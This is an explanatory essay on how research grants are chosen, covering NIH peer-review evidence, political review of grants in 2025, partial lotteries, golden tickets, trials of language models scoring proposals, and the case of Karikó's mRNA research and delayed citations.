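On 18 April 2025, under President Trump, the NSF began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including grants on diversity and on misinformation. By late May it had cancelled more than 1,600, many of them on Cruz's list. NSF staff could read the full proposals and the original reviews, but the researchers mostly received form letters that did not explain what was wrong with their project, so an outsider cannot tell how closely anyone had read the proposals.

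Trump made political review permanent on 7 August 2025 with an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. Each agency must have senior political appointees review its funding announcements and new discretionary grants. The appointees may take advice from peer reviewers but must not routinely defer to it, and grants must advance the president's priorities where the law allows. In justifying the order, Trump cited a 2024 study's claim that over a quarter of new NSF grants went to diversity and "other far-left initiatives". That matches Cruz's figure, which came from a keyword search with a high error rate.

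The democratic argument for the order is that appointees answer to a president whom voters can remove, while peer reviewers answer to nobody outside their field. The order also directs agencies to write their announcements in plain language. But an appointee who can read a proposal may still be unable to judge it, and "the president's priorities" is loose enough to justify almost any choice. Priorities are a reasonable basis for choosing between fields, but they are little help in deciding which chemist has the better idea.

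The court cases have mostly been about procedure. In June 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, had cancelled hundreds of grants unlawfully. On 21 August the Supreme Court voted five to four to let those cancellations stand for now, because claims over grant money probably belonged in a different court, but it left in place the judge's ruling against the policy behind them. A judge in California ordered the NSF and other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers, while a judge in New York refused to order the NSF to do the same for 16 states. In December the NSF told its staff that they could decide on proposals with fewer outside reviews. In January 2026 Congress gave the NSF about $8.75 billion, more than twice what Trump had requested.

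Cruz's list, unlike Proxmire's, is large enough to test. If one grant in 200 leads to a great success, about 17 of his 3,483 should. The simplest test would be to count the successes, but the cancellations have undermined it because nobody can know what a cancelled project would have found. They have also made another test possible, because some researchers got their grants back based on where they worked and who sued, which had little to do with the quality of their proposals. Comparing them with similar researchers whose grants were never restored could show, in ten or twenty years, what was lost through the cancellations.

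## NIH grant review and how well expert scores predict later value

President Trump's 2025 order told political appointees not to defer routinely to peer reviewers. How much harm this does depends partly on how well reviewers can pick out the best proposals. Most of the evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The agency has a budget of $47.5 billion and pays out more than 80% of it in grants, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). NIH reviewers have scored proposals for decades, so economists can compare the scores with what the researchers went on to produce.

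### How NIH turns opinions into a funding line

Sampat's *Taking Stock* traces NIH's two-stage review back to 1946. In the first stage, a panel of scientists called a study section judges scientific merit. At least three members read each proposal closely and score it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel normally discusses only the better-scoring half of the proposals. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), every member then votes, including those not assigned the proposal, and NIH averages the votes into one score.

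Some panels score more generously than others, so NIH converts many of these scores into percentiles, which compare a proposal with others that the same panel has reviewed. Lower percentiles are better, and a proposal that ranks tenth out of 200 is at about the 5th percentile.

In the second stage, the NIH institute that would pay for the work decides whether to fund it, with advice from a council. Until 2026 about half of the institutes used a "payline", according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. An institute with a payline at the 12th percentile would fund nearly every proposal that scored better and very few that scored worse, so a proposal at the 11th percentile might get two million dollars while one at the 13th got nothing.

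### Whether reviewers agree

NIH does not release the records of real reviews, so Pier, Brauer and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison simulated the process. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), they had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 proposals under NIH's procedures. They found no agreement about the quality of the proposals in either the scores or the written comments. The result of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

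Each reviewer was fairly consistent, giving worse scores to proposals in which they had listed more weaknesses. But Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that reviewers differed in the score they gave for the same number of weaknesses, so a proposal with three might get a 2 from one reviewer and a 5 from another.

Discussion seems to increase agreement within a panel but not between panels. The same team presented figures to NIH (2017) that use Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels that had discussed the same proposals was −0.05.

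NIH had eventually funded all 25 proposals in Pier's experiment, so reviewers who disagreed about them might still be able to tell proposals like these from weak ones. A later experiment partly addressed this problem by having 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, half of which had never won funding. Agreement was still low. With three reviewers per proposal, only about a fifth of the variation in average scores reflected differences between the proposals, and it would have taken about 12 reviewers to raise that to half.

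Nobody has found an easy way to reduce disagreement among reviewers. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether disagreement was associated with factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Several factors were, but most of the effects were small.

### Whether better scores go with better research

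Reviewers who disagree with each other could still be right on average. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this with 137,215 grants that NIH had awarded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers.

Li and Agha compared grants that the same study section had scored in the same year. They adjusted for the applicant's degrees, experience, university, and earlier papers, citations and grants. A simpler comparison could mislead, because reviewers might just favour famous scientists, whose papers attract citations anyway.

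Worse scores still went with worse results. In their model, each extra percentile point lowers the expected number of citations by about 1.6% (a factor of *e* to the power −0.0158). One standard deviation, a typical distance from the average score, was 10.17 points, and a score worse by that much predicts about 15% fewer citations.

| Result of the grant | Change when the score is one standard deviation worse |
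|---|---|
| Papers | −7% |
| Citations | −15% |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% of their year | −19% |
| Papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year | −22% |
| Patents that acknowledge the grant | −14% |

Before Li and Agha adjusted for the applicant's record and standing, the loss of citations was 20%. Most of the relationship between scores and citations remained after the adjustment, so reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that a list of publications could not have shown them. The relationship was strongest for the most-cited papers, which is evidence against the complaint that panels cannot recognise potential breakthroughs.

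The scores left most of the differences between grants unexplained, though. Half of the grants produced 116 citations or fewer, but a small number produced far more, which raised the average to 291.

### Why scores say little near the line

About a quarter of these grants had scores worse than the 20th percentile, which few institutes would now fund. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) excluded those grants and reanalysed the remaining 102,740. Scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations among the remaining grants.

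Fang's team also divided the grants into a more-cited half and a less-cited half. If one grant is picked at random from each half, the more-cited one has the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, percentile zero, 334 had produced no citations. Scores did distinguish grants at the 2nd percentile or better from the rest, but they were almost useless for telling apart grants between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, where paylines usually fell.

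Both results can be correct, because proposals that are far apart are easier to rank than proposals that are close together. As an invented example, suppose each panel score has a random error with a standard deviation of ten points, and two proposals' true scores differ by the amount in the left column.

| True gap between two proposals | Chance that the better one gets the better score |
|---|---|
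| 70 points | over 99.9% |
| 20 points | 92% |
| 10 points | 76% |
| 3 points | 58% |

A study of all proposals includes many pairs with large score gaps and finds that scores predict later value. But the payline, the score cutoff for funding, separates proposals that differ by only a few points. Consistent with this, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding 81–82% of the time for weaker proposals but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones, and that more expert pairs did not agree more often.

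However, Fang's result is easy to exaggerate. In the same data, each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average, so a ten-point gap would correspond to 96 fewer, a large difference given that the median grant had about 128. Chance outweighs this difference for any single applicant, but an agency that makes thousands of grants would still gain by preferring better scores. Some of the difference may be spurious, because citation rates rose over the period while paylines became stricter, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. On the other hand, Fang's team, unlike Li and Agha, did not adjust for differences between fields, which add noise that can hide a real relationship.

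Which proposals win funding also depends on which reviewers are available. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an analysis of 2,705 Australian proposals, of which 620 were funded. When the analysts simulated different selections of reviewers, 59% of the funded proposals lost in some simulations, and only 9% of all proposals won in every one.

### The proposals nobody can follow up

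Like Fang's team, Li and Agha could study only grants that NIH had funded. A rejected proposal has a score but usually no result, because nobody did the research, or somebody did it later with other money and a different plan. These data therefore cannot show whether panels regularly turned down brilliant but strange ideas.

*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* covers 2,063 proposals to an American biology institute but has results for only the 227 that were funded. This gap is especially limiting for a study of reviewer disagreement, because a proposal that one reviewer loves and the others dislike will probably be rejected.

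In 2009 Congress gave NIH extra money to stimulate the economy, and its heart, lung and blood institute used some of it to fund 165 projects that would normally have missed the funding cutoff. Wang reports that, per dollar, the papers from these projects had about as much citation impact as those from 458 projects that had met the cutoff. This suggests that the institute usually turned away some work about as good as what it funded. It doesn't show how the lowest-ranked proposals would have done, because the institute chose which projects to fund from below the cutoff.

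### NIH drops the payline

Since January 2026, NIH has required all its institutes to weigh scores alongside their own priorities and budgets, applicants' career stages and geographic balance. In August it proposed to stop reporting final scores and percentiles. Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026) explains that applicants and officials would see only whether a proposal was "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" (the next quarter) or "not discussed". The public can comment until 13 October 2026.

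Broad categories are a reasonable response to Fang's findings, because they don't separate the 11th percentile from the 13th. But an institute that can fund only a tenth of its proposals must still choose among the top quarter. Under the new system officials make that choice, and applicants will find it harder to tell whether it was made on scientific grounds. Evidence that reviewers cannot rank these proposals does not show that officials can. The best hint that officials can choose well comes from Li and Agha, who found that grants NIH had funded despite scores worse than 50 did better than those scores would suggest. But officials made such exceptions for only about 1% of grants.

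Reviewers are also under more pressure. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports that a record of more than 35,000 applications are under review for January 2027 and that most panels will discuss only 30–35% of their applications. R&D World's *What the NIH's new funding model means for your lab* adds that NIH has begun paying for some multi-year projects in full upfront, which leaves money for fewer new ones. The effective funding cutoff at the National Cancer Institute had fallen to the 4th percentile.

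### What a 40% smaller NIH would have missed

The Trump administration proposed cutting NIH's 2026 budget by about 40%. Congress refused, but the proposal prompted Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat to estimate what such a cut would have done in the past. As Project Hindsight did in the 1960s, they traced finished technologies back to the research behind them. They also had review scores, which Hindsight's investigators lacked, so they could estimate which research NIH would have turned down with a smaller budget.

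The four economists assumed that every institute would have had 40% less money from 1980 to 2007 and would have dropped its worst-scoring grants. They labelled those grants "at risk". Then they looked for connections between the grants and 557 drugs that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the counts:

| Connection | Drugs | Share of 557 |
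|---|---|---|
| A patent cites at least one NIH-funded paper | 331 | 59% |
| A patent cites at least one paper from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |
| At-risk research makes up at least a quarter of a patent's citations | 65 | 12% |
| A patent directly acknowledges NIH funding | 40 | 7% |
| A patent directly acknowledges an at-risk grant | 14 | 3% |

News reports focused on the 286 drugs. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* used the phrase "over half the drugs" just below its headline. That figure is accurate, but it is weak evidence that the drugs needed the at-risk grants.

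Suppose 40% of grants are at risk and a drug draws on four independent grants. The chance that at least one of the four is at risk is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. The real figure is similar: of the 331 drugs with any NIH paper behind them, 286 (86%) had at least one at-risk paper. Almost any drug that draws on several grants is therefore likely to be linked to at-risk research, even if none of those grants was essential. If each drug drew on ten independent grants, cutting only 10% of grants would still affect 65% of the drugs.

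The number of drugs the cut would have prevented depends on whether researchers could have managed without a particular grant. If a drug needs all four of its grants, losing any one prevents it, and the 87% is the right figure. If any one of the four would have been enough, the cut prevents the drug only when all four are at risk, which happens 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the time. For 331 drugs, these assumptions give a range of about 9 to about 288 lost drugs. The patents cannot narrow that range, since an inventor may cite a paper because the drug depends on it, because it gives useful background, or because a lawyer thought it prudent.

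The economists knew this, and as a stricter test they counted only drugs with a patent in which at least a quarter of the citations were to at-risk research. That reduced the count from 286 to 65. The lower number is more cautious, but it measures how often inventors cited such research, not whether they could have done without it. The test would exclude a drug whose patent cited forty papers if only one of them was at-risk, even if that paper was indispensable.

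The direct figure of 14, by contrast, can miss drugs that relied on public research. Good Science Project notes that more than 90% of the patents in the standard American register of drugs cite no government funding, although managers of industrial laboratories say in surveys that public science informs over 40% of their projects. A patent for a therapy based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR need not cite the microbiology of the early 1990s that led to the tool. The study also leaves out medical devices, vaccines, gene therapies and other biological drugs, and the scientists whom the lost grants would have trained.

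The study gives fairly good evidence that NIH could not have cut its budget by 40% and relied on peer review scores to protect future medicines. Of the 40 drugs with a direct grant acknowledgement, 14 (35%) had one for an at-risk grant, meaning a grant that such a cut would have eliminated. That is close to the 40% one might expect if scores were unrelated to whether a grant led to a drug. Forty drugs are too few, though, to rule out a moderate advantage for better-scoring grants.

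### Funding people instead of projects

If reviewers struggle to rank projects, a funder could instead choose scientists and let them decide what to work on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, does this. In the 1990s it gave outstanding biologists about five years of generous support, let them change direction, and tended to be lenient at the first renewal. Appointments now last seven years. An NIH grant, by contrast, pays for a specific project, and reviewers want to see preliminary results and a plan that looks likely to work.

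In 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with NIH-funded scientists. Because the institute picks scientists who are already outstanding, they limited the NIH group to winners of prestigious early-career prizes and gave more weight to those who most resembled the Hughes investigators. They then compared how each group's output changed after the Hughes appointments. The Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops and moved into newer topics, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

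The comparison cannot separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money, because Hughes investigators got more of both. The charity's selectors may also have spotted scientists who were about to do exceptional work, and adjusting for past papers would not correct for that. Still, other evidence points the same way. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined NIH grants that came up for renewal, using four measures of risk, including how far the scientist had moved from earlier work. On all four, NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. Scientists who know this have a reason to propose safe work. In a survey of researchers who had received Fast Grants, a fast private funding scheme, 78% said they would change their research a good deal if funders did not constrain them.

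These findings are consistent with Li and Agha's evidence that panels can recognise some breakthroughs in advance. A panel may give its best scores to exceptional proposals and still penalise a scientist whose last risky project failed.

Funding people rather than projects works best for scientists who already have a strong record. It would have done little for someone like Katalin Karikó, whose proposals on messenger RNA were rejected before she had much of one. It also doesn't solve the problem for outsiders, because those who cannot judge a proposal usually cannot judge a career either, except through prizes, citations and the opinions of colleagues.

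### Partial lotteries

Fang and colleagues proposed that NIH's reviewers pick the best fifth of proposals and then choose among them at random or according to the agency's priorities. The random version is a partial lottery. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) report in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that New Zealand's Health Research Council began one in 2013 and that the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and others have followed. The British Academy uses its lottery for small grants in the humanities and social sciences.

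Most of these funders reject everything below a threshold and choose at random from the rest. Goldberg's team objects that a clearly better proposal can lose to a worse one. Suppose reviewers score from 1 to 6 and every proposal that averages above 4 enters the draw. One proposal gets a 6 from every reviewer, and another gets a mix of 4s and 5s. Both have the same chance, so the second may be funded and the first rejected even though every reviewer scored the first higher.

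The Swiss National Science Foundation avoids this by estimating a range for the quality of each proposal. It funds proposals whose whole range lies above the funding line, rejects those whose whole range lies below it, and enters the rest in a draw. All the ranges in the draw overlap at the funding line, so no proposal there is clearly better than another. The method still discards some information, because a proposal that is probably just above the line has the same chance of funding as one that is probably just below it.

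Goldberg's team supports this point with a short proof about a funder who trusts its statistical model completely and wants the highest expected quality. A lottery's expected quality is an average over the choices it might make, so it cannot exceed the expected quality of the best choice. The funder would do at least as well by making that choice every time. Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify a lottery, even though funders often give it as the reason.

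A lottery makes sense for a funder that cannot estimate how likely its errors are and wants to guard against the worst case. Suppose two proposals have overlapping ranges and there is money for only one. If the second is better, a funder that always picks the first will never get the better proposal, whereas a coin toss gives it a 50% chance of doing so, whichever proposal is better. Goldberg's team designed a method that extends this idea to thousands of proposals and never funds a clearly worse proposal ahead of a clearly better one. In simulations based on Swiss grant scores and conference reviews, the method did about as well as existing ones on expected quality and better in the worst case. The second result is less impressive because the team built the method to do well by that standard.

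Lotteries also stop reviewers' prejudices from deciding close cases, and losers need not conclude that experts thought less of their work. But lotteries may not save much effort. Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, cite an estimate that applicants bear about 85% of the cost of a grant competition, while the decision process accounts for only 10%. A funder that randomises the last step but keeps the long application form therefore leaves most of the cost in place.

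The greatest benefit of a lottery for outsiders may be that it would let them see how much grants add. Winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by chance, so a funder could measure the effect of its grants by following both groups for ten years. Patent citations cannot measure this because they do not show what would have happened without the grants. The draw would have to be large and the follow-up long, because most of the value probably comes from a few successes.

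### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The idea is that averaging scores favours proposals no reviewer objects to over ones that a reviewer strongly supports. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer a golden ticket in one programme since 2017, and the National Science Foundation proposes trials in its 2027 budget request. Wang found that in four sections of a Swiss competition, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line, so reviewers would have many proposals to use golden tickets on.

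It is harder to tell whether those proposals deserve rescue, because rejected proposals usually leave no results. Wang instead studied papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, which publishes its reviews. Researchers can release their rejected papers elsewhere, where others may cite them. Wang used several rules to pick extra papers from 10,625 rejections between 2017 and 2024, then compared their later citations with those of other papers. One rule imitated a golden ticket by favouring papers whose highest score was far above the second highest, after allowing for the average. Another took the papers with the best average scores.

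Choosing rejected papers by average score picked more highly cited work than the golden-ticket rule, which chooses papers that only one reviewer strongly favored. When each rule could add papers equal to 10% of those the conference had accepted that year, the papers chosen by average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The golden-ticket rule did about as well as choosing rejected papers at random.

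This is the best evidence so far on golden tickets, but it is indirect because it uses conference review scores instead. Conference reviewers judge finished papers and can give as many high scores as they like. A reviewer with one golden ticket a year might save it for a proposal they have special knowledge of, which a high score doesn't necessarily reflect. Citations may also undervalue the unconventional work that golden tickets are meant to rescue, and Wang could verify citations for only about 70% of the eligible papers.

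The conference's rejected papers varied widely in quality, and scores are informative over a wide range, so the success of the average score doesn't necessarily contradict Fang's results. Funders usually hold lotteries among proposals that have already passed a threshold, where the average might have much less of an advantage. Wang's result gives a foundation with money for a few extra grants a good reason to look at the runners-up before holding a lottery.

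### Language models as reviewers

Reviewers are scarce and disagree with one another, so some funders have begun to consider using large language models to score proposals. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,267 British proposals in engineering and the social sciences from 2023. Because the proposals were confidential, the team used models small enough to run on a secure system without internet access. The models received the official criteria but only the vision and approach sections of each proposal. Each model scored a proposal several times with slightly different instructions, and the team averaged the results.

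The models' scores were too high and too close together, so the team looked only at how the models ranked the proposals. On the team's scale, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship between them.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Best model with a single reviewer | 0.19 |
| One reviewer with another | 0.24 |
| Best model with a single panel member | 0.14 |
| One panel member with another | 0.38 |

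The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, agreed with individual reviewers almost as well as the reviewers agreed with one another. It agreed much less well with the panel members who score shortlisted proposals before the final meeting. Those panel members had already seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which helps explain why they agreed with one another and biases the second comparison somewhat against the model.

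An earlier test in 2026 used 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994. The same model reached a correlation of 0.33 with expert scores when given only titles and summaries, but 0.24 when given the full text. With so few proposals, the difference could be chance. If it is real, the model gained little from the details of the method, which are what an outsider most needs a specialist to check.

Larger models would probably do better, and a funder could already use one in place of a weak third reviewer. The Spanish foundation la Caixa uses language models to identify proposals with little chance of success, and people check the rejections. This is the easier part of reviewing, since human reviewers agree most about weak proposals. But once applicants know a model will read their proposals, they can run drafts through a similar one and keep whatever wording raises the score.

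The British and Swedish tests measured whether models agree with experts, but experts' scores are poor predictors of which good proposals will succeed. A model that matched the experts perfectly would predict success no better. A more useful test would have a model score old proposals and check whether its scores predicted the results better than the reviewers' scores did. The results would have to have come out after the model was trained, because otherwise its training data might include them.

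## Messenger RNA, passed over by funders and by citation counts

Katalin Karikó's rejected proposals would be a poor test for such a model, because any model trained on recent text has learned that her work led to COVID-19 vaccines and a Nobel Prize. Her reviewers in the 1990s had only the proposals, and there were good arguments against funding them.

### A molecule that caused inflammation

Cells copy instructions from DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA), then read the mRNA to build proteins. If doctors could get mRNA into a patient's cells, those cells could make a missing protein, or a harmless piece of a virus that teaches the immune system to recognize it. Biochemists worked out in the 1980s how to make mRNA without growing cells. Few people then wanted to turn it into a treatment, because the molecule seemed unstable, it needed a carrier made of fats to get into cells, and laboratory-made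 mRNA caused inflammation (Nobel Assembly, 2023).

Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, joined the University of Pennsylvania in 1989 and set out to use mRNA as a treatment. *The forerunners and successful partnerships behind the BioNTech mRNA vaccine* recounts that she failed to win grants and moved from lab to lab, wherever someone would pay for her research. In 1995, by her own account, the university demoted her. If it did so because she had no grants, it was repeating the funders' judgement without adding its own.

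In 1997 she met Drew Weissman, a newly hired immunologist, at a photocopier. He studied dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system to invaders, and the two found that these cells treated laboratory-made mRNA as foreign. *Innovation in the 21st century* reports that a helpful clue came from transfer RNA, another type that cells make, which caused no reaction. RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, called nucleosides, and cells chemically modify some of them after assembling the chain. Transfer RNA has many modified nucleosides, while laboratory-made mRNA had none.

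Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues (2005), in *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors*, tested whether the modifications made the difference. They exposed human dendritic cells to RNA from several sources and measured an inflammatory signal that the cells released. Bacterial RNA, which has few modifications, provoked a strong reaction, while mammalian transfer RNA provoked no detectable reaction. When they made RNA with modified nucleosides in place of ordinary ones, the reaction shrank or disappeared. In a chain of 1,571 nucleosides, just three to six modified ones weakened the reaction measurably, and 14 to 29 cut it by about half. In dendritic cells taken directly from blood, only modifications of one nucleoside, uridine, reduced the reaction.

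In 2008 and 2010 Karikó and Weissman reported that modified mRNA also made cells produce much more protein.

### Which doubts were reasonable

Bansal's *From rejection to the Nobel Prize* (2023) reports that *Nature* and *Science* both rejected the 2005 manuscript. It appeared in *Immunity*, a leading specialist journal. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Nobel Prize for work that led to mRNA vaccines*, Weissman told the BBC that people at meetings would tell him mRNA would never work and ask why he didn't do something worthwhile.

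Little in the paper would have helped an outsider see its importance. Its title is about immune receptors and the evolution of RNA, and its summary mentions no treatment. Therapeutic RNA is the last item in the last sentence of the discussion. The paper did contribute to the theory of immunity, and a programme officer who read every word could have thought that was all it did.

The objections of the 1990s were mostly correct. Laboratory-made mRNA did cause inflammation, and nobody had a good way to deliver it to patients. A panel with money for one proposal in five could reasonably have funded other work. The claim that mRNA would never work was much weaker, even then. *The mRNA-Based Innovative Strategy* notes that researchers had got mRNA into the cells of living mice by 1990, and *The Bright Future of mRNA as a Therapeutic Molecule* describes an mRNA vaccine that produced an immune response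 in mice in 1994. After 2005 the objection about inflammation mostly stopped applying, but the one about delivery remained.

Funders did not entirely pass the work over, either. In the 2005 paper, Karikó and colleagues thank the NIH for three grants. They give only the grant numbers, which don't show whether the panels thought they were funding this work or other immunology. By 2010, five years after the key result, several companies were developing mRNA. Polanyi thought physicists took more than twice as long to accept quantum theory.

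### What else the vaccines needed

Medical Xpress (2023) names two other advances behind the vaccines. Researchers in Canada developed a fatty coating that helps mRNA get into cells, and studies at the NIH showed how to stabilise the coronavirus's spike protein, which the vaccines teach the immune system to recognise. Karikó's team had favoured a particular modified uridine, but later experiments found that a close relative worked better, so the vaccines used that. Both Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna licensed patents from the original discovery, according to the entry for *Suppression of RNA recognition by toll-like receptors* in an online bibliography of medical history.

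Karikó left Pennsylvania for BioNTech in 2013. Regulators approved both companies' vaccines in December 2020, after trials found that they gave around 95% protection. Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize in 2023.

Bansal blames the long delay partly on lack of funding and sceptical scientists. Both probably slowed the work, but earlier grants to Karikó would not have produced the fatty coating or the stabilised protein, and before 2020 nobody urgently needed a coronavirus vaccine.

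The difference her work made is hard to estimate. The German company CureVac tested a COVID-19 vaccine made of unmodified mRNA, which gave only about 48% protection. This suggests that modifying the nucleosides mattered a great deal, although CureVac used a lower dose and ran its trial when newer variants were spreading. Several vaccines made by other methods also arrived quickly, so the modified nucleosides should get credit only for the lives that the mRNA vaccines saved beyond those the other vaccines could have saved. That is probably still a very large number.

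### What a citation count measures

Citation counts measure the attention of researchers, who may cite a paper to build on it, to criticise it or to fill in background. If a company uses a discovery in a product and publishes nothing, the count stays the same.

Academia Europaea's *Karikó Katalin*, an undated list of her publications, gives 995 citations for the 2005 paper and 1,068 for a 2004 paper in which her team showed that mRNA sets off one of the immune system's sensors. Ranking the two by citations would put the paper that described part of the problem above the one that solved it. The older paper had an extra year to collect citations, which may explain the small difference, but even equal counts would poorly reflect the papers' importance for vaccines.

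Citation counts also rise with the size of a field. *Messenger RNA-Based Therapeutics and Vaccines* found fewer than 200 papers a year on the subject up to 2019, and 3,361 in 2021. If one in five of those papers cited the 2005 discovery, its yearly citations would rise from fewer than 40 to about 670, even if nobody had changed their opinion of it.

How long citations are counted matters most for neglected work. A funder deciding on a renewal after four or five years can use only early citations. This does little harm to most papers, whose citations peak within a few years, but for some papers the peak comes decades later.

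### Sleeping beauties

Anthony van Raan, a Dutch researcher who studies citations, gave the name "sleeping beauties" to papers that others ignore for years and then cite heavily. Early studies had to choose how many years counted as sleep and how many citations counted as waking. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced these choices with a single number, the beauty coefficient *B*.

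Let *c*(*t*) be the number of citations a paper receives *t* years after publication, and let *m* be the year in which it receives the most. Draw a straight line from the paper's first year to that peak. The height of the line in year *t* is

*L*(*t*) = *c*(0) + [*c*(*m*) − *c*(0)] × *t* / *m*

and the beauty coefficient is

*B* = the sum, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *m*, of [*L*(*t*) − *c*(*t*)] / max(1, *c*(*t*))

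Each year adds the gap between the line and the actual citations, divided by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none). The division makes early attention count heavily against a paper. Here is an invented paper that peaks in its fifth year:

| Year | Citations | Height of the line | Added to *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
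| 4 | 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The total is 30. *B* would be 4 if the paper had received five citations in each of years 1 to 4, and zero if its citations had risen steadily along the line.

Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22.4 million papers. The top 1% scored at least 33.21, and the top 1,000 scored at least 317.93. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, which researchers began to cite heavily in 2002. The scores ran continuously from ordinary papers to extreme ones, so the team concluded that sleeping beauties are not exceptional.

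That conclusion depends on the cut-off. A top 1% contains 1% of papers whatever their citation histories, and *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that users of the coefficient must still choose their own cut-off. Stricter definitions make sleeping beauties look very rare. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) started with 989,205 physics papers that nobody had cited in their first five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, then averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) used a looser definition of sleep and put the chance at about one in 1,000 for medical papers with few or no early citations.

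The 2005 mRNA paper probably was not a sleeping beauty in any strong sense. Its total of 995 citations isn't enough to tell, because *B* depends on when they came. If the paper had no citations in 2005 and peaked in 2021, then five citations a year from 2006 to 2020 and the other 920 in 2021 would give a *B* of 1,365, easily in the top 1,000. With 45 a year and then 320, *B* would be about 38, barely in the top 1%. The second history is more plausible, since immunologists had reason to cite the paper as soon as it appeared. If so, many researchers noticed the finding about immunity, but few funders or companies noticed what it meant for medicine.

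Neglected papers often start to attract citations because of something that happens elsewhere. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest coefficients, Ke and colleagues found that about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. A panel of specialists from a paper's own field might never have seen its value. *Sleeping Beauties of Coronavirus Research* calculated *B* for 15,363 papers published between 1965 and 2010, and all ten top scorers reached their citation peak in 2020, although they were no better than they had been in 2019.

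Even Eugene Garfield, who created the main citation index, was slow to get citations. By Ke's measure, his 1955 proposal for the index drew little attention for almost 50 years, and *Forsaking your own* (2025) makes a similar case about his later work on delayed recognition.

### Are new ideas at a disadvantage?

Funders could ignore delayed recognition if it affected only a few odd papers, but it would be more serious if early citations systematically undervalued new ideas. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, looked for such a pattern in the 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 in a large citation database.

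They measured novelty from reference lists. An article counted as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier article had cited together, and it scored higher if the journals were far apart in subject. For example, the first article to cite a journal on insect behaviour alongside one on bridge design would score highly.

Highly novel articles were more likely than others to end up among the most-cited 1%, but their citation counts also varied more. Over a short period, however, they were less likely to be among the most cited. Their additional citations came mainly from other fields, and the articles tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors (the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers) than expected. Wang and colleagues warned that funders who rely on early citations and impact factors may be biased against novel research.

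The pattern is convincing for articles that are novel in this sense, but reference lists are a rough guide to new ideas. A strange combination of journals can result from carelessness, and a brilliant new idea can appear in a paper that cites the usual literature. The 2005 mRNA paper might not have scored highly, because biologists had been citing journals on RNA and on immunity together for years. The study also uses later citations as the standard for judging early ones. It shows that the two disagree, and trusting the later count more is reasonable, but citations after 15 years still measure popularity.

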